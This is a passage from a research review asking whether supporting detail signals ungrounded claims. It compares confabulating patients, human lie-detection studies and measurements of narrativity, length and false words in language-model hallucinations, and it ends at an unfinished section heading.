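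Ciaramelli and Ghetti (2007), in *What are confabulators' memories made of?*, tested whether the sense of remembering goes with accurate detail. They compared 5 patients who confabulated, 7 patients who did not and 12 healthy people. Participants studied a list of words. Later, for each word they recognised, they said whether they remembered encountering it or just knew they had seen it, and reported two features of the context in which they had studied it. A feeling of remembering went with accurate reports of these features in the healthy people and the other patients, but not in the confabulators.

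In a second experiment, participants explained what they remembered. Confabulators mostly gave autobiographical information connected with the word rather than information about the moment they had studied it. A hypothetical patient shown the word "lantern" might talk about a lantern in his childhood home, which, even if real, would not be evidence that the word was on the list.

An earlier study, *When true memory availability promotes false memory* (Ciaramelli, Ghetti and colleagues, 2006), found that confabulators attached irrelevant information of this kind to both true and false memories, while other amnesic patients did not. Irrelevant detail may therefore help identify people who confabulate without showing which of their memories are false. If one language model is wordier and less accurate than another, pooling their answers could mislead in the same way as pooling different types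 of request.

These small laboratory studies measured detail about single words. They don't show whether a confabulated story has more detail than a true one. They do distinguish the feeling of remembering from accuracy about the source, which matters when reality monitoring is used to detect lies.

### Confabulations that are true

A confabulation can be true by luck. Bernecker imagines a hypochondriac who, with little or no evidence, seems to remember having had thyroid cancer, and who did have a cancer that nobody detected. He also cites a patient who has lost access to the facts of his life but happens to give his correct age.

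Bernecker argues that confabulations differ from memories in their causal history. A genuine memory depends on how the person represented the event in the past, so if that representation had been different, the memory would have been too. A confabulation lacks this dependence, much as an ungrounded claim does.

Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, agrees that confabulations can be true, and compares true ones to a hallucination that happens to match the scene in front of the person. He cites, for example, experiments in which researchers lead people to "remember" being lost in a shopping mall as children. If a participant really had been lost in a mall, the memory would be accurate but still a confabulation.

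Michaelian disagrees with Bernecker about what separates remembering from confabulation. In his view, remembering means constructing a simulation of a past event, which doesn't require information retained from that event. The process must instead be reliable, meaning that it tends to produce accurate results. Suppose a model has no information about a particular bridge, but guesses of "floods" are right nine times in ten for bridges of that kind. The guess might pass Michaelian's test even though it fails Bernecker's.

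Lucky guesses make detail look like a weaker sign of ungrounded claims than it is, because most studies can check only whether a claim is true. Suppose 60 of 100 ungrounded claims contain detail, compared with 40 of 100 grounded claims, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Suppose also that all the grounded claims are true and that 30 of the ungrounded ones are true by luck, with detail just as common among the lucky ones as among the rest. A study that sorts claims by truth will then find detail in 42 of 70 false claims (60%) and 58 of 130 true ones (45%), a ratio of about 1.3.

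### How far the comparison with models holds

Bortolotti finds that in both clinical and everyday confabulation, the speaker lacks the relevant information, does not intend to deceive, and fills the gap with something plausible. An ungrounded answer from a model often fits this description too, but models resemble patients less closely in how they produce their answers.

Many of the ordinary confabulations that Dalla Barba and La Corte describe were once true but are recalled in the wrong context. For example, C said that he had been working as an aircraft technician the year before, which had been true 30 years earlier. The closest parallel in a model would be an outdated answer, or an answer that gives an obscure bridge the history of a famous one. Garrow, the watchman with the lantern, never existed. Moscovitch describes spontaneous fantastic confabulations as "true inventions", but a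 watchman turning back carts is plausible. Because Garrow is both invented and plausible, neither group of confabulations is a good guide to how much detail such an answer will have.

Researchers also disagree about whether patients are filling gaps at all. Moscovitch, following the psychologist George Talland, says that primary confabulations usually serve no purpose, and that patients don't produce them to please the listener or cover a lack of knowledge. In his theory, a damaged memory search returns something wrong, and the patient says it without checking it properly. Secondary confabulations fit the gap-filling account better, because the patient is trying to reconcile conflicting beliefs.

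A model may resemble a confabulating patient in failing to check its output, but it is an open question whether the model has internal information that would allow a check. To study this, researchers have begun testing whether models can identify the source of what they produce.

Confabulating patients and language models may differ most in how often they give no answer. Patients often give none, whereas training can reward models for guessing and perhaps for detail. Patients undergo no comparable training after a brain injury. Even a precise likelihood ratio for patients would therefore be a poor estimate of the ratio for a model.

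## Experiments on lie detection in people, and whether they carry over to models

Liars know that what they say is false, unlike confabulating patients, who believe what they say. Psychologists who study lying have often counted the details in people's accounts, and on average they find more in true accounts than in false ones. A detector that treated detail as a warning sign would need false accounts to contain more detail. Whether the finding applies to language models depends partly on why liars give less detail.

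### From a theory of memory to a test for lies

The test began as a theory of memory. As Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022) explain in *Verbal Lie Detection*, Johnson and Raye argued in 1981 that memories of real events differ from memories of imagined ones. People perceive a real event, so they tend to remember what they saw, heard, smelled, tasted or touched. The event also happened at a particular place and time, so they tend to remember where objects were and the order of events. An imagined event comes from the person's own thinking, and the memory of it is more likely to contain traces of reasoning, such as "I must have had my coat on, as it was very cold that night".

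A carter who met the watchman at the bridge might remember the smell of the river and that Garrow stood to the left of the road. Someone who only imagined the meeting might say that there must have been a watchman, since no council would leave a dangerous bridge unguarded.

In the early 1990s, researchers turned this theory of reality monitoring into a lie-detection method of the same name. They assumed that truthful people recall an event they experienced, while liars recall one they imagined. Coders count the sensory, spatial and temporal details in a transcript and treat a high total as a sign of truth. Criteria-Based Content Analysis, which German psychologists formalised to assess children's testimony, also includes the amount of detail among its 19 signs of truth.

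Nahari and Nisin (2019) point out in *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars* that the original theory was about honest mistakes. A liar may add sensory detail on purpose to convince people, which someone with a false memory has no reason to do. In this respect, the theory fits a model that fills a gap in its knowledge better than it fits a liar. However, the theory also depends on perception, and a model has never seen the bridge it describes. Everything it writes about the bridge comes from text, whether or not any of that text was about this bridge. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect more sensory detail in the model's grounded answers than in its ungrounded ones.

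### How large the difference is

Psychologists usually report such differences as an effect size, *d* or *g*, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, an effect size converts directly to an AUC. The table lists AUCs converted this way from several meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results). Each AUC is for a detector that treats less of the cue as a sign of lying.

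| Cue | Effect size | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 88 behavioural cues | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Spatial detail | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Checkable detail | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Temporal detail | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Total reality monitoring score | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Checkable detail, when the interviewer asks for it | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Agreement with evidence the interviewer holds | 1.06 | 0.77 |

The first row comes from a 2003 meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues, and the others from meta-analyses that Vrij and colleagues review. The figures for reality monitoring pool 40 studies. A detector that treated *more* detail as a sign of lying would have an AUC of about 0.35 on the same data.

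Suppose we call an account detailed if its reality monitoring score is above the midpoint between the average for true accounts and the average for lies. With an effect size of 0.55, about 61% of true accounts and 39% of lies are then detailed, so the likelihood ratio for lies versus true accounts is 0.64. If 20% of accounts are lies, a detailed account has a 14% chance of being a lie, and a sparse account has a 28% chance. These changes are about as modest as those in the earlier invented example with a ratio of 1.5, but in the other direction.

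An effect size of 0.55 with a cutoff at the midpoint would give an accuracy of only 61%, but some published accuracies are higher. *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions* (Kleinberg, van der Toolen and colleagues, 2018) cites reviews by Masip and colleagues and others in which researchers used such details to classify 63% to 82% of people correctly. One likely reason for the difference is that researchers often choose the weights for several cues using a set of statements, then measure accuracy on the same statements.

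### Judging by detail and nothing else

People who rely on intuition are poor at detecting lies. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) cite a meta-analysis in which 24,483 judges were right only four percentage points more often than chance. They suspected that judges struggle to combine many weak cues, so they ran nine studies to test whether people would do better with one good cue.

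In three of the studies, people read students' written accounts of what they had done on campus in the previous 15 minutes. Half of the writers had just acted out the theft of an exam and pretended they had been doing ordinary things. Judges who could use any cue did hardly better than chance at spotting the lies, even though the researchers offered money for accuracy. Other judges rated only how detailed each account was, without knowing that the study was about lying.

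In the two larger studies, higher average ratings of detail predicted truth with AUCs of 0.71 and 0.72, and higher ratings of how checkable the account was did so with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The researchers then applied the best cutoff from each study to the other. They classified 65% to 67% of statements correctly by detail and 69% to 70% by checkability, compared with 50% to 52% by unguided judgment. Both studies used the same 64 statements, so the researchers did not test the cutoffs on new liars. Detail also outperformed unguided judgment in a further study with German interview transcripts.

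The best result came from live interviews with 23 truthful people and 21 liars. Interviewers scored each account for detail from 0 to 10 and believed anyone who scored at least six. They were right about 91% of the truthful people and 67% of the liars, or 79% overall. Scores below six were almost eight times as common among liars, but that ratio depends on only two truthful people who scored that low.

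In the last two studies, judges who considered detail along with three other cues were less accurate than those who considered detail alone (54% against 59%, and 59% against 66%). This may not apply to software detectors, because people have to combine the cues in their heads, while software can learn how much weight to give each cue if it has enough labelled data.

Verschuere and colleagues acknowledge that they told participants to lie, and that people with more at stake might add more detail to their lies. Their truthful participants were also "both willing and able to provide specific details", because they had just done what they described. A model often has such details about a famous bridge, but even a grounded answer about an obscure one might be short.

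Looking for detail can also backfire. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, observers watched either a truthful interviewee or a liar. Overall, they rated the truthful one as more detailed, but those told to look for detail were worse at recognising the liar. The study used only one interviewee of each kind, so this result may reflect that liar's fluency more than a flaw in the method.

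*How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* accepts that the total amount of detail seems to be the most diagnostic verbal cue but argues that it is impractical. Counting details requires a transcript, which a border guard doesn't have. This objection doesn't apply to a model's answers, which are already text.

### Results that did not repeat

Most of this evidence concerns past events, and the cue has worked less well when people talk about their plans. In an experiment by Warmelink and colleagues, 84 ferry passengers travelling from Portsmouth to Caen either told the truth or lied about the reason for their trip. Truthful passengers mentioned more specific times, such as "half past seven" (effect size 0.54).

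Kleinberg, Warmelink and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment*, with 79 passengers on a ferry to the Dutch island of Terschelling. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, so they couldn't choose the analysis that gave the best result. This time liars gave slightly more specific times (effect size −0.14), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The data were 3.6 times as likely if there was no real difference as if there was one. Liars also gave significantly more spatial detail, about 9.7 items per 100 words compared with 7.5 for truth-tellers.

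In the weekend study by Kleinberg, van der Toolen and colleagues, liars wrote about an activity the researchers had assigned to them. They mentioned more people and places than truthful writers did, both in the first experiment and in a second with new participants. The researchers suggest that liars may over-prepare. Another possible explanation is that the assignments included an extra detail, as in "throwing a party with your friends at your favourite pub", which gave the liars people and a place to mention. The study also illustrates the problem with fitted weights. A classifier that was right about more than 80% of people in the first experiment was right about only 63% in the second.

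People with real plans may have few details to offer. A liar can make up a time for lunch when an honest traveller has not yet decided on one. Whether detail suggests honesty or lying may therefore depend on how much honest speakers know. This varies even more for a model, because users ask it about both well-documented people, such as Einstein, and people who left no record, such as an obscure watchman.

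Small studies and selective publication may also have greatly inflated many published effect sizes, as Luke argued in *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019) using simulations and data from earlier research. For example, with 40 people in each group, a difference has to reach an effect size of about 0.45 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.2 and journals printed only significant results in the expected direction, every published estimate would be more than twice the true size, and so would their average in a meta-analysis. Luke concludes that it is impossible to tell from the literature whether any given effect is real or a false positive.

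Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, calls research on deception cues a "poster child" for the replication crisis in social science, but he thinks the number of details is probably the best documented cue. The breadth of the research also supports this cue. According to Vrij and colleagues, more than 20 laboratories contributed to the meta-analysis on reality monitoring. People describing past events probably do usually give more detail when they tell the truth, though the true effect is likely smaller than 0.55.

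### Why liars leave details out

Liars may give less detail because they can't invent it or because they don't want to risk it. Vrij and colleagues describe two experiments that separate these explanations. In the first, everyone carried out the same mission, and the liars had to lie only about why they had done it. The interviewer then asked only what they had done. The liars could answer this truthfully, but they still gave fewer details. In the second, liars had to leave out one part of a mission and describe the rest truthfully, and they gave less detail about the rest. They were also more likely to report keeping their stories simple, and those who reported this gave fewer details.

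Unwillingness alone can therefore produce the effect. Liars have good reason to be brief, since each extra fact could give an investigator a lead or contradict something they say later.

Neither explanation for liars' brevity obviously applies to a model that lacks the facts, because it can invent a name easily and has no secret to protect. The human results therefore don't show whether detail in a model's answer suggests that the answer is grounded or ungrounded. Without those reasons for brevity, ungrounded answers would be about as detailed as grounded ones, unless something else made them more detailed.

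Nahari's verifiability approach starts from the observation that liars also have a reason to give detail. They believe a detailed account sounds honest, but they worry that someone will check it, so they may give plenty of detail that nobody can check. The approach counts an activity as checkable if the speaker did it with a named person or in front of one, if a camera recorded it, or if it left a trace such as a receipt or a phone call.

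Nahari and Nisin argue that this strategy hides the difference in the amount of detail but not in the kind of detail. They also make two predictions, which were untested when they wrote. The first is that liars will describe sights and sounds without giving a place or time, because a sensory detail can be checked only when the speaker says where and when it happened. Vrij and colleagues report early support for this. The second is that liars who mention another person will prefer "a neighbour" to a name, because a name is quicker to check.

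In a meta-analysis of 14 studies, liars gave fewer checkable details than truthful people, with an effect size of 0.42. The effect size rose to 0.80 when interviewers asked people to include details that an investigator could check. This technique could also be tried on models. Without that request, checkable detail was no better than the total reality monitoring score at distinguishing liars from truthful people, although the two figures come from different sets of studies. In the experiments by Verschuere and colleagues, ratings of checkability and ratings of detail also had similar AUCs. The evidence that the kind of detail matters more than the amount is therefore strongest when someone asks for checkable detail, which a user reading a model's first answer usually hasn't done.

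The meta-analysis also measured a shortage of checkable detail, not a surplus of uncheckable detail. An account that names two witnesses and then describes a lantern has no such shortage, because someone could question the witnesses. To show that the lantern is a sign of lying, researchers would have to find that liars give more uncheckable detail than truthful people do.

The watchman's story only partly fits the human pattern. A cautious human liar might have included the lantern on the kitchen shelf but would have avoided the year 1931 and the name Thomas Garrow, because a reader could look for both in old records. Models also invent references to books and articles, which are among the easiest details to check. They would rarely do this if they avoided checkable details as liars do.

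Training could still give models a similar habit without any fear of exposure. Suppose a grader checks names and dates against records and penalises false ones, but cannot check details such as a lantern in the scene. A model trained this way should learn to leave out invented names and dates but keep inventing details the grader cannot check. Uncheckable detail would then be a better warning sign than detail in general, but only for models trained with such a grader. None of the experiments on human liars tests this.

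The largest effect in the table, 1.06, comes from interviews in which the investigator already had evidence and compared the person's answers with it. Vrij and colleagues note that the methods work better when more evidence is available, but warn that experimenters design these studies around the evidence. A user who can check a model's core claim directly will probably learn more by checking it than by counting details.

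### A lie detector applied to text from a model

A classifier trained on human accounts might be a convenient way to find ungrounded text. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) cite a meta-analysis in which such classifiers averaged 74.4% accuracy, better than human judges. They then measured how accurate one such classifier remained after a person or a language model had rewritten the accounts.

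The researchers trained the classifier on Hippocorpus, a collection of stories about personal events that people had either remembered or imagined. It reached an AUC of 0.86 on stories not used in training. The researchers then selected stories that it classified correctly and confidently, and asked people and the model Llama 3.3 to rewrite them so that the classifier would misclassify them. Each person and the model had up to ten attempts per story. After exclusions, 501 sets of attempts remained, 223 by people and 278 by the model.

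| Outcome | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that the classifier then labelled true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Truths that the classifier then labelled lies | 52.2% | 4.2% |

People could make stories seem either more truthful or less truthful about half the time, but the model could only make them seem more truthful. Its versions scored higher on reality monitoring and used fewer words about thinking, even when the goal was to make a true story sound false. People lowered the reality monitoring score when they wanted a story to sound false and raised it slightly when they wanted it to sound true.

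The researchers also asked the model for a single ordinary paraphrase, with no mention of deception. The classifier then labeled 35.4% of the lies as true, but only 0.8% of the truths as lies. Because the researchers had picked stories on which the classifier was very confident, any rewriting was likely to lower its confidence. But that should have affected true stories as well, and their scores hardly changed. The difference suggests that a classifier trained on human writing tends to label the model's ordinary prose as truthful.

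After the model's rewriting, the classifier detected only 9% of the lies, although its AUC was still 0.77. It labelled nearly everything true but still tended to give the lies lower scores, so a different cutoff would have caught more of them. Someone who applied the original cutoff to text from a model would conclude that almost all of it was true.

The study tested one classifier and reports the attacks of one model, chosen because it was the most effective of three. The model always worked from a story in its prompt, so its versions of both the remembered and the imagined stories were largely grounded in this report's sense, and the study doesn't compare grounded with ungrounded text. The results do suggest that a lie detector built for people would be poor at detecting ungrounded claims from a model, because the style of the model's prose can hide the differences the detector relies on.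 A detector for models would need training examples of grounded and ungrounded text that models wrote.

### Readers and model judges who trust detail

According to Vrij and colleagues, people are more likely to believe an account the more detailed they think it is, so liars who add detail are right to expect it to help. Nahari and Nisin cite a 1989 paper by Bell and Loftus, *Trivial persuasion in the courtroom*, whose subtitle mentions "the power of (a few) minor details". The findings on past events give people some reason to trust a detailed account from a person, but not detailed text from a model.

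Language models treat detail in much the same way when they judge whether someone is lying. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) asked three models to identify lies in courtroom testimony, people's descriptions of friends and enemies, and hotel reviews, and to explain their decisions. Half of the 1,600 reviews were fakes that the dataset's creators had paid people to write. The models often gave specific detail, or the lack of it, as their reason, and those decisions were right between 58% and 86% of the time, depending on the model and the type of statement.

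Miah and colleagues looked more closely at 86 of the hotel reviews in which Llama 3.1 mentioned specificity. It labelled 19 of them truthful because of their detail, and 7 of these were fake. It labelled the other 67 deceptive because they lacked detail, and 13 of these were real. The researchers see this as over-reliance on one cue, but their counts also show that detail was informative here. The model found it in 7 of the 61 fake reviews and 12 of the 25 real ones, a likelihood ratio (fake to real) of about 0.24. This ratio probably overstates how well detail indicates truth, because the model was right about 77% of these reviews, compared with 65% of all the reviews in which it mentioned specificity.

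The models did best with courtroom testimony, where Llama 3.1 was right in 86% of the 29 cases in which it mentioned detail. Miah and colleagues suggest that detail is more informative in legal settings. However, the testimony labels come from verdicts, so testimony counts as deceptive if the court found the defendant guilty. If jurors tend to believe detailed witnesses, detail will correlate with the "truth" label even when the jurors are wrong. The hotel reviews don't have this problem, because the people who compiled them knew which ones they had paid for.

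In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested whether language models detect lies better when given an explicit theory of deception. They used seven theories, four models and 700 statements, about half of them true. Across 39,200 judgments, the models were right 54.6% of the time, about the same as people. Accuracy was highest, at 58.8%, when the models were told to look for details and for complications, which are awkward circumstances such as two friends missing each other because they waited at different entrances.

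The choice of theory had a much larger effect on how often the models labelled statements true. Models guided by the verifiability approach labelled only 32.2% of statements true, while those guided by truth-default theory, which holds that people normally tell the truth and believe one another, labelled 88.1% true. The first figure is probably low because the collection included hotel reviews and opinions about friends, which often contain little that anyone could check even when they are sincere. Instructing a model that reviews chatbot answers to distrust uncheckable detail could likewise make it reject many more grounded claims without making it much better at finding ungrounded ones.

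## Comparisons of grounded and ungrounded text

Researchers can test whether ungrounded text contains more detail by collecting grounded and ungrounded answers and measuring the detail in each. Very few have done this for language models. The closest attempt, *Confabulation* by Sui and colleagues, compared the narrativity of hallucinated and true replies in three collections of dialogue. Narrativity covers only one kind of supporting detail, such as the story of Garrow turning back carts until dark. A detail like the year 1931 adds almost no narrativity.

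### Narrativity in hallucinated and true replies

Sui and colleagues trained several story classifiers and scored the replies with the one that seemed to work best on dialogue. The classifiers recognised stories in two sets of test texts with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.85. Their mistakes add noise to the scores, so a better measure might separate the replies more clearly.

The three collections differ in who wrote the replies. In FaithDial, people answered questions using a passage of background knowledge. BEGIN is a smaller, similar collection, with replies by people and by older language models such as GPT-2. HaluEval pairs correct replies with false ones that ChatGPT wrote. The table gives standard deviations in brackets, and each AUC is for a detector that treats a higher score as a sign of hallucination.

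| Collection | Hallucinated replies | True replies | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 (0.178) | 0.518 (0.186) | 0.65 |
| BEGIN | 0.658 (0.183) | 0.561 (0.187) | 0.64 |
| HaluEval | 0.655 (0.138) | 0.638 (0.168) | 0.53 |

Sui and colleagues report the averages and standard deviations but not the AUCs, which we can estimate by assuming that the scores in each group follow a bell curve. For FaithDial, the score of a random hallucinated reply minus the score of a random true reply then also follows a bell curve, with an average of 0.620 − 0.518 = 0.102 and a standard deviation of √(0.178² + 0.186²) = 0.257. The average is 0.102/0.257, or about 0.40 standard deviations above zero, so the hallucinated reply scores higher about 65% of the time, which is an AUC of about 0.65. The same steps put the average 0.37 standard deviations above zero for BEGIN and 0.08 for HaluEval.

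The effects in FaithDial and BEGIN are modest, about as large as the reality monitoring effect in human lie detection but in the opposite direction. In FaithDial, roughly 45% of the hallucinated replies scored above 0.664, compared with a quarter of the true ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. If 20% of replies were hallucinated, a reply scoring above this cutoff would have about a 31% chance of being hallucinated.

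In HaluEval, whether true or false replies score as more story-like depends on the cutoff. A quarter of the true replies scored above 0.768, compared with slightly less than a quarter of the false replies. The false replies had a higher average only because fewer of them had very low scores. A detector that flagged the most story-like replies would do no better than chance.

### What the regression coefficient means

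Sui and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to predict the odds of hallucination from the narrativity score, counting partly hallucinated replies as hallucinated. The coefficient was 0.631, so moving from the lowest possible score, 0, to the highest, 1, multiplies the odds by e^0.631, or about 1.9. Most replies' scores are much closer together than that, and the odds for two replies one standard deviation apart differ by only about 11%.

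The coefficient is highly statistically significant, but mainly because the sample is so large. The fitted equation gives a 59% probability of hallucination at a narrativity score of 0 and 73% at a score of 1, so with a 50% cutoff it would label every reply as hallucinated. The reported fit is only about 0.2% better than that of a model that gives every reply the same probability.

The paper describes this as a regression on FaithDial and BEGIN, but its 43,842 observations equal the total for all three collections (21,445 + 2,397 + 20,000). HaluEval supplies 10,000 of the 13,991 true replies, and these are more story-like than the true replies in FaithDial, so pooling shrinks the gap between the hallucinated and true averages to about 0.02. Under the bell-curve assumption, the reported averages imply coefficients of about 2.8 within FaithDial, 2.6 within BEGIN and 0.7 within HaluEval. The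 published figure therefore greatly understates the association in FaithDial and BEGIN.

### Who wrote the replies, and what counted as true

People wrote all the replies behind the FaithDial result, so it isn't about language models. It also uses "hallucinated" in an unusual sense, to mean that the supplied passage doesn't support the reply. If someone chatting about a bridge writes, "My grandfather drove a cart over it every market day," and the passage doesn't mention the grandfather, the reply counts as a hallucination even if the story is true. Personal anecdotes are story-like and almost never in the passage, so the labelling probably accounts for some of the association.

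The true replies in FaithDial and BEGIN include everything that the annotators did not label as hallucination. In FaithDial, this covers generic and uncooperative replies as well as those that the passage supports. A reply such as "That's interesting" makes no factual claim and tells no story. FaithDial's true replies average 0.52 and its hallucinated replies average 0.62. If half of the true replies had this little content and averaged 0.42, the other half would average 0.62, the same as the hallucinated replies. Sui and colleagues pooled these types, so their figures don't show how much of the gap comes from replies with little content.

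They also compared hallucinated replies from FaithDial with versions that annotators had rewritten so that the passage supported them. The originals were generally more story-like. Both replies in each pair belong to the same conversation, so a difference in topic cannot explain the result. But the rewriting removed unsupported material, and if that material included anecdotes, the rewritten replies would be less story-like even if every original reply's core claim had been sound.

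HaluEval has the opposite weakness, because ChatGPT was instructed to write plausible false replies for it. That instruction may have led it to imitate the style of true replies, which a model that answers without the facts might not do. The small difference in HaluEval is therefore weak evidence that spontaneous errors look like true answers.

BEGIN is the most relevant of the three because it includes mistakes that models made without being told to make them. But its averages mix replies by people with replies by models far weaker than current ones. If the models hallucinated more often than the people, a difference in writing style between the two could look like an effect of hallucination.

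None of the three collections has a separate label for the core claim. In FaithDial, about two-thirds of the replies had both a hallucination label and a truthful one, and their average score was 0.606, nearly as high as that of the fully hallucinated replies. This group could include a reply that correctly gave floods as the reason for the bridge's closure but also contained the invented detail about Garrow. The study is therefore better evidence on whether unsupported additions are story-like than on whether a story makes the core claim less likely to be true.

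### Storytelling as a resource

Sui and colleagues argue that people use stories to make sense of incomplete information, and that models' confabulations may reflect a similar, useful ability. They did not set out to build a detector, and they think trying to eliminate confabulation entirely could damage models' ability to produce coherent narrative.

To support this, they scored the dialogues for coherence and found that more story-like text was also more coherent. The association was statistically significant but tiny (pseudo R² of 0.004, where 1 is a perfect fit). They acknowledge that this doesn't show that being story-like makes text more coherent, and that experiments with readers would have to establish whether people benefit.

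Narrativity could be useful to a novelist, who would want a model that can invent a detail such as a lantern. It could also be a warning sign for an engineer, who would want to know that the detail was invented. Coherence could make the engineer's problem worse, since a coherent story is more persuasive.

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Confabulation*, explored whether confabulation could help fill gaps in historical records. They took timelines of 156 little-documented people from a collection of Black writing, hid one event in each, and asked models to guess it. OpenAI's GPT-5-chat did best, with up to 59.7% of its guesses close enough in meaning to the hidden event to count as correct. Prompts that encouraged hallucination improved the results. Guesses can therefore often be roughly right when the surrounding facts narrow down the possibilities. However, GPT-5-chat may have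 recalled some answers from its training text, and the researchers couldn't rule this out because they could check for these people only in the training text of a different model family, OLMo-2.

If storytelling and confabulation rely on the same mechanisms, weakening one should weaken the other. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*. They used a tool that splits a model's activations into simpler features, found the features most active on story-like text, and switched them off. The models then wrote less story-like text and did worse at choosing the right ending for a story. Switching off the same number of random features had smaller effects.

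Liu and colleagues then measured whether the altered models gave more probability to supported replies than to hallucinated ones in FaithDial and BEGIN, and more to truths than to common misconceptions in the TruthfulQA test. The results were mixed, which counts against the idea that a general storytelling ability drives models' false claims. However, both models are small, and they rated ready-made replies rather than writing their own.

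### Wrong answers tend to be longer

Length is a cruder measure of detail than narrativity, but it is easy to compute. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that wrong answers to short factual questions tend to be longer than right ones. The experiment used three sets of questions and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and another model judged the answers. The length of a single answer predicted errors with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. Semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when the same question is repeated, had average AUCs of 0.77 for Llama and 0.73 for Mistral.

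Each label here applies to an answer to a specific question, so this comes closer to testing the core claim than the dialogue studies do. The paper suggests that models add context to keep a wrong answer coherent, and that one error leads to others. If so, length would reflect the same kind of gap-filling that produced Garrow.

A simpler possible explanation is that some of the extra length came from refusals, which the study counted as hallucinations even though they don't contain invented detail. The prompt asked for concise answers, and a refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer that" is much longer than an answer such as "Carnegie Mellon". Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they re-evaluated 14 hallucination detectors, which gave higher scores to answers that expressed uncertainty than to confident errors. The length comparison would have to leave out refusals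 and hedged answers to show whether wrong answers contain more supporting detail.

Answer length also depends on who the user claims to be. In an experiment in *Wrong with Confidence*, five models answered medical questions with and without a sentence about the user. Answers averaged 188 words when the user gave no identity, and about 260 to 270 when the user claimed to be a patient, a physician or a researcher. A length cutoff tuned on answers to anonymous users would flag many more answers to users who gave an identity, even if those answers were no less accurate.

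### Which words are false

Another approach is to check each part of a long answer. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, labelled the words and phrases in 157 biographies that ChatGPT had written. The table gives the share of each type of word that belonged to a hallucinated phrase.

| Type of word | Share hallucinated |
|---|---|
| Numbers | 36.2% |
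| Common nouns | 33.6% |
| Proper nouns | 30.9% |
| Adjectives | 28.9% |
| Prepositions and similar words | 11.7% |

Numbers and names were much less reliable than prepositions, partly because of the labelling rules. Yeh and colleagues counted neutral words such as "he" and "on" as correct, so if a biography gave the wrong birthplace, the false part would be the name of the town. A fairer comparison is with other words that carry information. Proper nouns were slightly more reliable than common nouns, and numbers were slightly less reliable. People's names were wrong only 13.4% of the time, probably because the prompt named each biography's subject.

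A word's position in its sentence made a larger difference. Only 9% of the first six words were hallucinated, compared with 25% in the middle and 36% of the last six. Writers often put the main statement first and add a place, date or circumstance at the end, so the pattern fits the idea that additions are less reliable than the statements they follow. But sentences also often begin with "He was" or the subject's name, which are hard to get wrong.

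These results bear on the added-detail question. To answer the core-claim question with the same biographies, researchers would have to choose one important statement in each, such as the person's occupation, and test whether it was wrong more often in biographies with more names and numbers.

Lists of error types have a similar limitation. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic questions and answers, includes "over-specific addition" as an error type for details more specific than the evidence allows, even if the model has not invented an event or source. Annotators can identify these errors only by comparing an answer with the evidence, and counting them doesn't show how often correct answers contain equally specific details.

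The subject of a question can also make a type of detail look suspicious. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined 800 replies to real users and found hallucinations in 31.4% of them, but the rate was 60% for questions about mathematics and for questions about dates. Answers to such questions presumably contain many numbers, so counting numbers would partly just identify the subject. Rates can vary even more across tasks. In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) found that between 4% and 86% of the separate facts in GPT-4's answers were false, depending on the task.

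One of Ravichander and colleagues' tasks could help answer the core-claim question. They asked models to describe famous meetings between people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. Any description of such a meeting has a false core claim, so all its details support something that never happened. Ravichander and colleagues recorded only whether a model declined to describe the meeting. Researchers could also ask about real meetings between equally well-known people and compare the numbers of names, dates and anecdotes in the two sets of answers.

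No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the number of names, numbers and other specifics in current models' answers when the core claim is true and when it is false. Researchers could start with the public outputs and correctness labels from *Wrong with Confidence*, although the models' instructions limited how much they elaborated.

### Guesses worded like ordinary answers

*Wrong with Confidence* tested whether models' wording reveals that they are guessing. Five open-weight models answered 142 factual questions in two forms. The full form contained everything needed to answer, and the reduced form left out the main subject. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Both forms had the same correct answer, so the topic and the difficulty of the underlying fact stayed constant.

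The models asked for clarification or declined to answer for about a third of the reduced questions. When they answered, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the full questions. A model that names a tribe without knowing which chief the user means is guessing, so the reduced questions produced many ungrounded answers, as intended.

The wording gave little sign of this. The models hedged in 27.3% of wrong answers to reduced questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to full ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 answers to reduced questions mentioned the missing information or said which subject the model had assumed. Across both forms, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, which is why the AUC for hedging was only 0.56.

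This is good evidence that confident wording doesn't distinguish guesses from knowledge, but it is much less informative about supporting detail. The researchers instructed the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which discouraged them from adding names or anecdotes, and did not count such additions. A model allowed to write freely might word a guess about the chief's tribe as confidently as a fact but still add more detail to the guess.

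### True and false answers matched for detail

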